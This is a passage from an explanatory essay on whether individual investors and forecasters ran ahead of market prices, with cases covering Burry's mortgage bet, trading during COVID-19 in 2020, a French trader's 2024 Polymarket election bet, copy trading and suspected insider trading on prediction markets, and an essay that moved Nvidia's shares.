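An earlier article by Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, also accounts for the cost of holding a position. An investor who pays to keep a bet open wants to start just before others do. By that standard Burry started far too early. But he expected that nobody would sell insurance at 2% once other people noticed the bad loans, and he could not have known that premiums would fall first.

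### What the professionals believed

Abreu and Brunnermeier's explanation requires traders who know that the price is wrong. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked for such knowledge among people who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning loans into bonds. They found that these people had not protected themselves against a fall in house prices when buying and selling their own homes. The test is imperfect, because people do not sell the family home every time they expect prices to fall, but it suggests that many insiders shared the general optimism and were not knowingly waiting for the right moment to get out.

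*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi and colleagues, 2008) found that analysts had modelled a fall in house prices, understood that it would cause heavy losses on subprime loans, and judged it unlikely. Burry agreed with them that falling prices would ruin the bonds, but he thought a fall was more likely. Three years of insurance at 2% a year cost 6% of the sum insured, a reasonable price for someone who thinks the chance of a total loss is about 5%.

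This makes the lag harder to measure. In early 2005 the prospectuses supported Burry's conclusion, but a careful reader could still have thought it much less likely than he did. The price is harder to defend in 2006, when premiums kept falling even though house prices had begun to fall and the bad loans already exceeded the cushions.

Burry was not the only person to act on the idea. The archive of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, lists interviews with others who had bet against housing, including Steve Eisman, Kyle Bass, and Jamie Mai and Ben Hockett of Cornwall Capital. The commission warned against the suggestion that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. Burry says that nearly every institution that failed had somebody at least as farsighted as he was, though never in the top job.

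### One success among many forecasts

In 2010 Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, called Burry's insights a "statistical illusion" and suggested that he might just have been a very lucky flipper of coins. Many people predict disasters, and some of them will be right by chance. Suppose that one pessimist in twenty has real insight and is right 60% of the time, and that the others are right 10% of the time. After one correct prediction, the chance that a given pessimist has insight is

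$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.24$$

This is almost five times the original 5%, but it still leaves odds of three to one against.

Burry's written reasons are better evidence than the result, because he had told his clients which bonds would fail, why, and in which half-year. But his explanation was incomplete. He notes that by December 2005 loans only six months old were going unpaid unusually often, long before their interest rates were due to rise.

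His later forecasts have had mixed results. In the 2011 lecture he warned that the Federal Reserve was debasing the dollar and suggested, perhaps half in jest, opening a bank account in Canada. American inflation stayed near or below 2% for most of the following decade, and by early 2016 the Canadian dollar had lost about a third of its value against the US dollar. In November 2025, *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* (Ren, 2025) reported that Burry had bought options that would pay if Nvidia or Palantir shares fell, and was returning his clients' money.

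A fair estimate of how often people like Burry beat the price would have to count every such bet, including those made by funds that no longer exist. Abreu and Brunnermeier describe two funds from the internet boom of the late 1990s whose managers correctly judged technology shares to be overpriced but made no money from that judgment. The Tiger hedge fund refused to buy the shares and closed because its returns could not keep up. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, bought them anyway, expecting the rise to last a little longer, and resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

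## COVID-19, January to March 2020: did individuals see it before the market?

Burry bought his insurance about two years before mortgage bond prices fell. In early 2020, share prices fell only a few weeks after the first serious warnings of a pandemic, and people still dispute whether the market was slow to react. Some say that well-informed amateurs reading public news saw the pandemic coming while American shares were climbing to a record. Others say that share prices fell as soon as there was good evidence that the virus was spreading outside China. If so, the amateurs were at most days ahead, or they misremember how early they were.

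| Date | The virus | Investors and amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China | |
| 20 January 2020 | China confirms that the virus passes between people | Shares of American companies that trade with China are already lagging |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency | |
| 2 February | The *New York Times* reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic | |
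| 10 February | | Wei Dai buys options that pay if American shares crash |
| 17 February | | Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how markets ought to respond |
| 19 February | | The S&P 500 reaches a record of 3,386 |
| 21–23 February | Outbreaks grow in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and Italy locks down almost 50,000 people | |
| 24 February | | Shares fall sharply |
| 25 February | American health officials call spread in the United States a matter of time | |
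| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | |
| 12 March | | The S&P 500 loses 9.5% in a day |
| 16 March | Recorded deaths worldwide reach 7,180 | Option prices first reflect the full crisis |
| 23 March | The Federal Reserve announces support for company borrowing | The S&P 500 reaches its low, 34% below the record |

Vasileiou (2021), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis in the Time of COVID-19*, calculates that the S&P 500 rose 1.3% between 2 and 29 January and another 2.0% between the WHO's declaration of an emergency and 21 February. The index's daily movements were about as small as in 2019. Vasileiou argues that investors should have been worried, because hundreds of thousands of people had flown from China to the United States before travel restrictions began on 2 February. Those flights were a good reason to expect cases in America but a weaker reason to expect a crash, since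 earlier viruses had also crossed borders and done little economic damage.

### Which companies would suffer

Some companies' shares fell behind while the index stayed calm. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, studied the shares of the 3,000 largest American companies. They measured each company's exposure to China by how often its annual report mentioned China in connection with importing or exporting. Between 2 January and 21 February, companies with any such exposure returned 2.27% less than comparable companies without it. Companies that earned more of their revenue abroad, in any country, also fell behind.

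Part of this gap opened before China confirmed that the virus passed between people. In an early summary of their work, Ramelli and Wagner estimated that share prices reflected about half the effect of relying on Chinese suppliers by mid-January. No American company mentioned the virus on a conference call with investors until United Airlines did on 22 January, so someone comparing share prices could have had a hint before the managers spoke. The early effect was small, though, and a trade deal between the United States and China makes it harder to interpret. Ramelli and Wagner say only that sophisticated investors may have been acting on news from China.

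The average company's shares lost 39% between 2 January and 20 March, effectively all of it after 21 February. In those last four weeks, exposure to China no longer hurt a company's shares, but debt did. Companies whose debt was one standard deviation higher, a difference of 23% of their assets, lost about three percentage points more. Companies with plenty of cash lost less.

### How much they would suffer

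Prices can reflect which companies will suffer before they reflect how much, because the two depend on different judgements. As with the four shuttle contractors, traders had a list of companies to choose from. Someone who expected trouble in China could look up which companies bought or sold there, then buy shares in an electricity company and sell an importer short. That bet makes money if the importer does worse than the electricity company, even if the whole market rises.

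A loss confined to companies that trade with China barely shows in an index. About 42% of the companies reported such trade. If they lost 2.27% and the virus did not affect the rest, the average share would be about 1% lower. At January's volatility, the S&P 500 would typically move almost 4% over the same 35 trading days for other reasons.

The level of the whole index depended on the chance that the virus would shut down economies outside China. Investors had almost no experience to help them judge that chance. According to *Almost nobody knew*, a 2020 Morningstar column by John Rekenthaler, the last fall in American shares associated with a disease was in 1920, and even that link is debatable.

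A record index doesn't prove that investors thought a crash impossible. If they had put the chance of a 34% crash at 5%, the index should have been only 1.7% lower than otherwise. Option prices are much more sensitive. The *VIX*, an index calculated from them, measures how large a movement in the S&P 500 investors are paying to protect themselves against. It stood at about 16 until 20 February, which corresponds to a typical movement of about 6.5% over two months. Adding a 10% chance of a 34% crash in that time would have made it

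$$\sqrt{0.065^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.34^2} \approx 12\%$$

and the VIX would have been about 30. Even if nothing else could have moved shares, a VIX of 16 left room for only about a 4% chance of such a crash.

Jackwerth (2020), in *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?*, estimated the probabilities that option prices implied for future levels of the S&P 500. He found no noticeable sign of the virus before 20 February, early signs of concern by 28 February, and the full effect only on 16 March. On that day the prices fitted two scenarios for December, a 42% chance of an index around 1,505 and a 58% chance of one around 2,966. The 42% overstates how likely investors thought a crash was, because they pay extra for protection against one.

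The delay continued after the news from Italy. *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) studied futures on the VIX, which are contracts on its later value. In late February and early March, their prices rose slowly and stayed well below statistical forecasts that used only the data available at the time. Trading strategies based on that gap made money. This is hard to reconcile with the view that prices kept pace with the evidence, since by then everyone could read about the outbreaks outside China.

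### Wei Dai's options

The best-known amateur bet came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed an early form of digital money. He described it in an *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020) on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, whose members often call themselves rationalists. Around 10 February he had bought *put options* on the S&P 500. His contract would pay the amount by which the index was below 3,000 on 17 April, and nothing if it was above. The 3,000 level was 11% below the record the index was about to set.

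At first the index kept rising, which confused him, and he was down 40%. By late February he was up 125%, and then 700%. At their peaks, the first put was up 2,600% and a second, which needed an even larger fall to pay off, was up 5,200%.

When his gain reached 700%, he inferred that on 10 February the market had priced in less than a one in eight chance of things getting this bad. This holds if an option's price is a fair average of what it may later be worth. A one in eight chance of being worth eight times its price would account for the whole price, so the chance cannot have been higher. His position peaked at 27 times his stake, and by the same reasoning the market had priced in less than a 4% chance of that. This is close to the limit that the VIX implies.

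This ended his own belief in market efficiency, but he also listed the ways he had been lucky. He hadn't known that options were unusually cheap, and he hadn't foreseen the oil price war between Russia and Saudi Arabia or how badly American agencies would handle testing. He also mentioned that his father was born in Wuhan and that he had visited the city several times, which is close to what Hayek called knowledge of particular circumstances.

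The obvious precedent was the influenza of 1918, when share prices had not fallen much. In late February he added a new argument that shares might fall much further this time, because wartime censors had played down the 1918 epidemic and kept people going to the factories. Anybody could have made this argument from a history book, but he thought of it only after prices had begun to fall.

He was slower to see the end of the crash. He wrote that he had paid too much attention to discussions of the epidemic and too little to the government, whose rescue measures were faster and larger than he expected. He sold some of his options, but too few and not close enough to the bottom, and lost about 80% of his paper profit, though he still made roughly ten times his stake.

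Schiff Sovereign's *How I lost 100% of my investment on the Corona Virus* describes a bet like Wei Dai's, made in the same weeks. The writer bought puts on the S&P 500, expecting to make about ten times his money if the virus spread. They expired on Friday 21 February and he lost his whole stake. Shares plunged the following Monday. His analysis of the virus was as good as Wei Dai's for the purpose of the bet, but his options expired eight weeks earlier.

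### People who trusted the price

Others reached the same conclusion but decided not to act on it. On 17 February Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, asked on Twitter how markets should respond to what looked like an obvious coming pandemic. Most people who discussed it agreed that prices should be falling, but most then trusted the prices over their own judgement. One blogger, who had not actively traded shares for a decade, thought about it for a long time, then sold a tenth of what he owned and bought respirators.

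The economist Scott Sumner publicly sided with the market. On 5 February he noted that stock prices seemed inconsistent with experts' predictions of a pandemic. He had no strong opinion and kept his shares. In April he wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that he had been wrong. One reader replied that he himself had bet on a fall before the crash, but only a little, because he believed too strongly in market efficiency.

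This is a real-world example of Hellwig's puzzle. The forum readers' deference probably made little difference to the S&P 500, because the savings of a few hundred people could not have moved it. But if professional investors reasoned the same way, their deference could have kept prices high for a while.

The index was at best a forecast of company profits, but people who deferred to the market also took its record high as a forecast that there would be no pandemic. A 5% chance of disaster would hardly have changed the index, but it is enough reason for a household to buy food and medicine.

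People who waited for prices to fall before protecting their savings did badly. Jackwerth found that the firms that trade through the options clearing house bought protection in the four weeks before 16 March, in time for the crash. Ordinary customers bought it heavily in the four weeks before 16 April, when the index was already recovering. Option prices on 16 March implied that the index would be at about 3,009 in December, but it was back at 2,992 by 26 May.

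### When could anyone have known?

The lag in prices can be measured from several defensible starting dates. By 24 February, five weeks had passed since China confirmed that people were infecting each other, three weeks since the experts' comments in the *New York Times*, two weeks since Wei Dai's purchase, and one weekend since the outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea. Ramelli and Wagner point out that news also kept arriving. On any given day, nobody can say whether a price was responding to that day's news or still adjusting to last week's.

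Sceptics argue that the amateurs were not ahead of the experts or the market. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after American health officials had given their own warning and more than a week after share prices began to fall. On this view, most of its members began to worry when everybody else did, and a few very profitable trades have sustained a flattering belief that the community was early.

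The sceptics are right about the forum as a whole, but a few individuals did recognise the risk before prices reflected it. Wei Dai bought his options two weeks before the crash, and he says that on 8 February he was already collecting ideas for limiting the pandemic, which he sent to people who worked on preparedness. Experts had reached the same conclusion before him, and his advantage over other investors seems to have been that he believed the public warnings and was willing to bet on an event that would probably not happen.

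Hindsight makes it harder to judge the investors who did not see the danger. Rekenthaler told some friends that if many people had recognised it in mid-February, shares would have been cheaper. His friends objected that he could answer any evidence this way, and he thought they had a point. Even without that argument, he concluded that investors had been "wrong, but rationally wrong". Each year researchers predict dozens of events that never happen or that hardly matter to investors, such as Ebola. Jackwerth found that the S&P 500 had not reacted to SARS or to the 2009 swine flu either.

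Sumner adds that China had its epidemic under control within weeks, and in April he expected Australia and New Zealand to nearly eliminate theirs by mid-May. In February it was reasonable to think that America might do the same.

This justifies a low probability of a crash, but perhaps not one as low as 4%. If an investor had accepted the experts' view and put the chance of a pandemic at 60%, a 4% chance of a crash would imply that only one pandemic in fifteen causes a crash. Past pandemics gave some support for that. But by the middle of February China had kept millions of people under quarantine for weeks, which suggested that governments might respond to this virus differently. One of Sumner's readers had expected the virus to spread and argued that the important surprise was the shutdowns. The death toll fits that view, since the world had recorded about 7,000 deaths when option prices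 reflected the full crisis.

### Forecasts written down in advance

To settle who was early, we would need dated forecasts, with probabilities, of events defined beforehand, from people chosen before anyone knew the result. Wei Dai's trade doesn't meet this standard because he first described it in the thread after it had more than doubled. He agreed that other people should discount it, since winners are more likely to speak up. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman reportedly made 10,000% by betting that companies' borrowing costs would rise. But Rekenthaler notes that Ackman's fund had lost money every year from 2015 to 2018, so nobody could have known that this was the year to follow him.

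A few dated forecasts exist. In the February thread, one reader wrote that it seemed plausible that 60 to 160 million people would die within about a year. When others challenged this, he put the chance of more than 50 million deaths at 10%, then lowered it to 5% after further reading. Another reader expected fewer than a million deaths because of the measures to contain the virus. In late January, a post on a neighbouring forum had put the chance of more than 50 million deaths above 2%. A commenter noted that this was in line with Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public and scores them.

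In the written record, amateurs gave small probabilities to a catastrophe and disagreed by a factor of fifty or more about the number of deaths. Recorded deaths stayed far below 50 million, but a single event that did not happen gives little reason to prefer a 2% forecast to a 10% one. These forecasts were also about deaths, while share prices fell because economies closed, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

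The logarithmic scoring rule from the automated prediction markets shows what a fair record would have to contain. Suppose that somebody gave each new outbreak a 20% chance of causing a crash while option prices implied 4%. The forecaster's score, relative to the price, is

$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.04} \approx 1.61 \ \text{if shares crash}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.80}{0.96} \approx -0.18 \ \text{if they do not.}$$

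One success offsets eight false alarms, but a ninth leaves the forecaster behind. To know whether the amateurs did better than the price, we would need to know how many earlier outbreaks they had worried about. Another of Sumner's readers recalled a member of the community who was right about this pandemic but had said the same about the last three outbreaks. By this rule, that person would still be ahead, with one success and three false alarms.

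## The French trader on Polymarket, 2024: private research that outsiders saw only as a price

Wei Dai's bet was far too small to affect the S&P 500, but in October 2024 one trader bet enough on Polymarket to move a price that television channels were quoting as a forecast of the American presidential election. Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, and at the time it did not accept bets from Americans. One of its contracts paid a dollar if Donald Trump won.

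The trader, a Frenchman who asked reporters to call him Théo, had worked for banks and now managed his own money. DL News' *How one trader's $26m Trump bet exposed Polymarket's prediction problem* traced his largest account's steady buying back to 7 October. He started from public evidence. Polls had understated Trump's support in 2016 and 2020, and Théo expected them to do so again because some Trump supporters avoid pollsters or hide their choice. The Block reported after the vote that he had also noticed Trump did better in polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote.

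### Asking about the neighbours

Joe Nocera of The Free Press later interviewed Théo and the pollster he hired, in an article that Packer (2024) reprints as *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*. On 15 October Théo asked the polling firm YouGov to survey three swing states within a week. He had already bet $30 million. He did not tell Ashley Grosse, who ran the survey, that he was betting.

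The idea came from researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, MIT and the University of Southern California, who had been asking people since 2016 how their social circle would vote. In 2016 and 2020, this predicted the national popular vote better than asking them how they would vote themselves. YouGov asked about 1,200 people in each state both questions.

| State | How people said they would vote | How they thought their neighbours would vote | Result |
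|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Harris 49–46 | Trump 52–37 | Trump by 1.4 points |
| Pennsylvania | Harris 49–47 | Trump 52–37 | Trump by 1.7 points |
| Wisconsin | Trump 48–47 | Trump 52–36 | Trump by 0.9 points |

Théo saw these figures at the end of October, sold nearly everything he could sell quickly, and raised his stake to $80 million across 11 accounts. He won about $85 million.

Answers to the neighbour question pointed to the right winner in all three states but overstated his lead by 13 to 15 points. Answers to the ordinary question pointed to the wrong winner in two states, but their margin was off by less than five points in every state. Grosse suggested that Democrats in Michigan often live in mixed neighbourhoods and know that many of their neighbours support Trump.

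Théo predicted the winner correctly, but his arithmetic was weak. He gave Trump a 60% chance in each of three states and reasoned that Harris, who needed all three, had at best a 10% chance of winning the presidency. If the results were independent, her chance of winning all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If the states always moved together, it would be 40%. Théo's own theory was that the polls were wrong in the same direction everywhere, which implies a chance well above 6% and perhaps well above 10%.

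He also took comfort from Polymarket, where Trump's odds in those states were between 55% and 60%, and told Nocera that the poll "aligned perfectly" with them. But he had been buying those contracts himself, so the odds he took as confirmation probably partly reflected his own opinion.

### The price beside the polls

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compare the forecasts for the last month of the campaign.

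| Source | Average chance of a Trump win, 7 October to 5 November |
|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% |
| Betfair (a British betting exchange) and bookmakers | about 58% |
| Kalshi (an American exchange) | about 57% |
| PredictIt (an exchange with a limit of $850 per contract) | 53% |
| Three forecasting models based on polls | 50 to 51% |

The averages don't show that Polymarket's price peaked at 66 cents in late October. How much of that peak was due to Théo is uncertain. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* points out that Polymarket had stayed about four points above Metaculus, the forecasting website, until early October, and that the gap grew to 13 points at the height of Théo's buying. Alexander estimates that the price would have been about 54 cents without that buying.

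The other betting markets had also moved towards Trump, but their prices weren't independent support because traders compare markets and buy wherever a contract is cheaper. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) measured which of nine platforms tended to move first. Polymarket led over five-minute intervals and Betfair led over an hour, so Betfair's prices were not simply following Polymarket's. Moving money between platforms was slow, and prices for the same contract differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

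By the eve of the vote Polymarket's price had fallen back to about 60 cents, although Théo says he had by then staked another $50 million. Other people's selling must have outweighed his purchases. Someone watching the price would therefore have learned nothing from the neighbour poll, since the price fell while Théo, the only person who had seen the poll's results, was buying because of them.

### Research or manipulation

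Before the vote, the purchases had at least three plausible explanations: the buyer had good information, he had a strong opinion and money to spare, or he was pushing up Trump's odds to create a sense of momentum. Harry Crane, the statistician who later wrote the comparison with Strumpf, told DL News that the market was moving either irrationally or on a smart bettor's information, and that large bettors often know something. In the same article, the economist Douglas Campbell said he was prepared to bet against the buyer, who he said didn't know what he was doing.

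Rajiv Sethi, an economist who had studied earlier election markets, suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was likely. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's motive was known. Polymarket investigated and concluded that the trader was acting on "personal views of the election."

Théo's general argument came out a few days before the vote, but he kept his private poll to himself until the day after the election. MishTalk's *Meet Théo, the Man Who Bet $30 Million on Trump Winning* quotes at length from the *Journal*'s interview, in which he said that the polls were underestimating Trump and that he had no political agenda. To check that he controlled the accounts, the reporter asked him to bet on whether Taylor Swift would announce a pregnancy, and one of the accounts placed the bet minutes later. But the *Journal* could not establish that the money was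 his own or rule out links to Trump's allies.

Knowing his reasons would have helped people judge the price. Anyone who had seen the survey could have asked whether a 15-point lead among the neighbours was believable and what it implied for the chance of winning, neither of which was possible from the price alone.

### What one election can show

Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the forecasters at 50% were right and a 10% chance that Polymarket was right at 60%. Then Trump wins. Alexander works out that your confidence in the forecasters should fall only to

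$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.88$$

because a Trump victory was nearly as likely on their view as on Polymarket's. Théo's own forecast was bolder, at 90%. Someone evenly torn between his figure and 50% should end up 64% in favour of his.

He won other bets too, but they were not independent tests of his judgment. He gave Trump a 65% chance of winning the popular vote when Polymarket's bettors put it below 40%. A Republican who wins the popular vote is almost certain to win the presidency, so the chance of winning both bets was close to the chance of winning the popular-vote bet alone. After both bets won, someone who had considered the 65% and 40% estimates equally likely to be right should be about 62% confident in the 65% estimate.

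Crane and Strumpf score the national forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Polymarket scored 0.166 and the three models between 0.241 and 0.252, where lower is better. These scores are averages over thirty days, but there was only one outcome, so the forecast that gave Trump the highest probability was bound to score best. If Harris had won, the same forecasts would have put Polymarket last.

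Alexander's deeper objection is that the price depended on how much one man bet. If Théo had bet half as much, the price would have been lower, but Trump's chances would have been the same. Alexander thinks Théo was an intelligent person with a good argument who got lucky, and that equally intelligent people had good arguments for Harris. The neighbour question's record in earlier elections is better evidence for Théo's method than his winnings are, although that record covers the national vote, not swing states.

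### Buying because others have bought

According to DL News, Trump supporters copied Théo's bet. In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices one after another and ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that this can be perfectly rational in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (1992). Whether it happens in a market depends on whether the price moves.

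Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a candidate wins, and both outcomes are equally likely at first. People arrive one at a time. Each has private evidence that points to the right outcome 70% of the time and can see what earlier people did. The price starts at 50 cents, and after every trade a dealer resets it to the best estimate of the contract's value given all the trades so far.

The first person's evidence favours the candidate, so she values the contract at 70 cents and buys. The second person's evidence agrees. With two such pieces of evidence, the chance of a win is

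$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.845$$

and he buys too. The third person's evidence points the other way and cancels one of the two favourable pieces.

| Person | Evidence | Price on arrival | Own estimate | If the price moves | If the price stays at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | 0.50 | 0.70 | buys | buys |
| 2 | for | 0.70 | 0.845 | buys | buys |
| 3 | against | 0.845 | 0.70 | sells | buys |

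When the price moves, the third person sells, and the dealer learns of her contrary evidence and lowers the price to 70 cents. When the price is fixed at 50 cents, she buys in spite of her evidence, because the contract is still worth 70 cents. The fourth person knows that she would have bought whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He also buys whatever his own evidence, as does everybody after him.

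If the candidate is going to lose, a cascade of this kind can still lead everyone to buy. The chance is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, assuming that people who find the evidence evenly balanced go by their own private evidence. A million more buyers would not reduce that chance, because none of them adds any evidence.

What a copier earns also depends on how far the price has already moved. Someone with no evidence of his own who arrives after the second purchase pays 84.5 cents for a contract worth 84.5 cents on average, so on average he gains nothing and loses any fee he pays. The first buyer made 20 cents on average because she bought before the price reflected what she knew.

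*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998), by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky, proves that a moving price prevents herding if traders are uncertain only about how an event affects the asset's value. If they are also unsure whether the event has happened, they may herd, but this need not distort the price, because the market gives less weight to trades made during the herding. If they are also unsure how good other traders' information is, herding can push the price far from the asset's value for a while.

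Laboratory evidence mostly agrees. Experiments with a fixed price have repeatedly produced cascades, but when Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had subjects trade in sequence at a price that responded to each trade, the subjects rarely herded. Some still ignored their private evidence by declining to trade.

Polymarket in October 2024 was close to Avery and Zemsky's hardest case. Outsiders didn't know how good the big buyer's information was, and at first they didn't know that the accounts belonged to one person. If the two buyers in the example were one person with two accounts and a single piece of evidence, the price would still rise to 84.5 cents, but the contract would be worth 70 cents. Someone who copied the trades at that price would lose 14.5 cents per contract on average.

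A real exchange also has no dealer who works out what each trade implies. A purchase raises the price to whatever the next seller will accept. On 25 October another Polymarket user bought $3 million of Trump contracts at once, and the price briefly touched 99 cents. Someone who copied that purchase at 99 cents could have gained at most one cent per contract.

The third person's sale keeps the price right, but it was hard to make on Polymarket. An American who thought the price too high needed software to disguise his location and two kinds of cryptocurrency account. Alexander guesses that such a person would sensibly risk about $2,000, so it would have taken at least 15,000 of them to match Théo. These limits to arbitrage are more ordinary than the ones Burry faced.

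### Accuracy over many contracts

Studies of thousands of contracts are better evidence about prediction markets than one presidential election, though their results don't all agree. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes their finding that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. That order is nearly the reverse of the exchanges' ranking for the presidential race, but the exchanges listed different contracts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges.

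Crane and Strumpf score forecasts of the same contests, where a lower score is better. Over 19 Senate races, Kalshi and Polymarket (both 0.090) nearly tied with the model from the website FiveThirtyEight (0.094). In 24 House of Representatives contests, the model did clearly better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 against 0.241. Kalshi had opened those House contracts only six days before the vote, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for its main presidential contracts. Few people will research a district race for so little money.

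*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and finds that prices in political markets are consistently too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 60 cents has therefore paid out more than 60% of the time. This mildly supports the people who thought Trump's price was too low, although a pattern across thousands of contracts is weak evidence about any one of them.

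In 2024 people often complained that young men with cryptocurrency accounts could not represent the electorate. The trading records that Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf show that its election traders were 86% male and half were under 30. But most of the money came from places that had voted heavily for Harris, and 60% of it was bet on Republicans. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris. Those who traded more than a hundred times accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home area was unrelated to which side they took.

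A few accounts also dominate trading on Polymarket. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that 1% of Polymarket wallets account for 79% of the money traded. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* describes a study of 1.72 million accounts that classed about 3% as skilled. When the researchers tested those accounts on later data, 44% still counted as skilled. That is far more than luck would produce, but most of them no longer qualified.

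### Copying the winners

Every trade on Polymarket is visible on a public blockchain, and several services rank the most profitable accounts so that customers can copy them. These customers follow a person instead of a price, but they usually know no more about the reasons for a trade than people who follow the price.

In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) built a program to copy trades from accounts they had chosen for their record of winning, and ran it in October 2026. The program placed a one-dollar order within five minutes of each trade it decided to copy, paying at most five cents a share more than the original trader had. In 20 purchases with real money, it paid more than the original trader 13 times, about the same five times and less twice. The typical difference was one cent. It lost $3.04 on $20.36.

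The later price probably cost the copier well under a dollar, at a cent or less a share, so most of that loss must have come from the copied trades themselves. Twenty trades can easily do badly by chance. A larger simulation with 283 purchases made a profit of $44.18, but it would have lost money without a single trade on a cryptocurrency's price, which earned $56.07.

Jia and Sun also tested whether winners keep winning. An account that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next, compared with one that had not. The advantage shrank when they left out accounts with no gain or loss, so part of it reflected the difference between active and idle accounts.

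Copiers do worse where a formula sets the price. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) studies joke cryptocurrencies whose price rises automatically with each purchase. Even an instant copier pays a higher price than the trader being copied, a difference the paper calls the imitation penalty. Copiers using the paper's statistical models lost money even when the models correctly identified profitable traders.

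### Accounts that knew the answer

Some traders get ahead of the price without working anything out. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe a Polymarket account that began buying at an implied chance of 17%, 71 minutes before news broke of the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026. It made about $553,000. Another account turned $38,500 into roughly $485,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In April 2026, the CBS News programme *4/24* reported the arrest of an American soldier who had allegedly helped plan the capture and bet on it.

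Mitts and Ofir screened two years of Polymarket trading for bets that were unusually large, well timed, one-sided and profitable. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million. The high win rate is partly a result of selecting for profit, though they report that it far exceeds what chance would give.

The screen cannot distinguish trades based on inside information from trades based on good research. According to Coinlive, most of the 20 most suspicious trades were bets on the 2024 election, whose result nobody could have known in advance. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), which compares several methods of this kind, concludes that no statistic can establish whether a particular trader held inside information. Observers had the same difficulty with Théo until interviews settled the question.

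Other traders copy suspected insiders. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* identified 152 accounts that specialised in one or two subjects, bet on military events and won at least three quarters of their bets at long odds. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and automated accounts copied positions that these accounts had already taken. A foreign intelligence service could have watched the same trades, so someone who only wants to know whether an attack is coming might learn a great deal from the price, even without knowing the reasons behind it.

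The suspected insiders earned an average return of 132%, which is high partly because the researchers selected them for winning. The large traders lost 2% on average and the automated accounts lost 1%. Those averages include bets that were not copied, so some of the copying may have been profitable.

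## Two essays that moved share prices, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Jeffrey Emanuel published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, though he had no bet of his own. On the next trading day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record for any company. In February 2026 the shares of several companies fell the day after the firm Citrini Research named them in an essay. Both essays were free to read, so their readers learned the reasons along with the conclusion, whereas Théo paid for private research, bet on it, and kept it to himself until he had won. It is hard to say how much of each fall the essays caused, or whether the sellers had learned anything.

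### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Emanuel had worked as an analyst at two large hedge funds and had followed neural networks since 1998. According to a MarketWatch profile reposted on SemiWiki, he began writing the essay on Friday 24 January, after talking with a friend at a hedge fund, and finished early on Saturday. He posted it on the website of his YouTube transcription service and shared it on Reddit, X and an investor forum.

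*The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarises Emanuel's argument. Nvidia was keeping 75 to 90% of the price of some products as profit, which gave other companies a strong reason to compete. Its software advantage was shrinking, and its largest customers were all designing their own chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, V3, about 45 times more efficiently than its competitors, and was selling access to another, R1, for a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for a model of similar quality. Emanuel concluded that Nvidia's exceptional profits might last only a few years, which would not justify a share price of thirty times earnings. Of the 67 professional analysts who followed the company, 61 recommended buying the shares and none recommended selling.

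Almost all the facts about DeepSeek were already public.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek's paper on V3 gives a training cost of about $5.6 million |
| 10 January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, praises DeepSeek on a popular podcast |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
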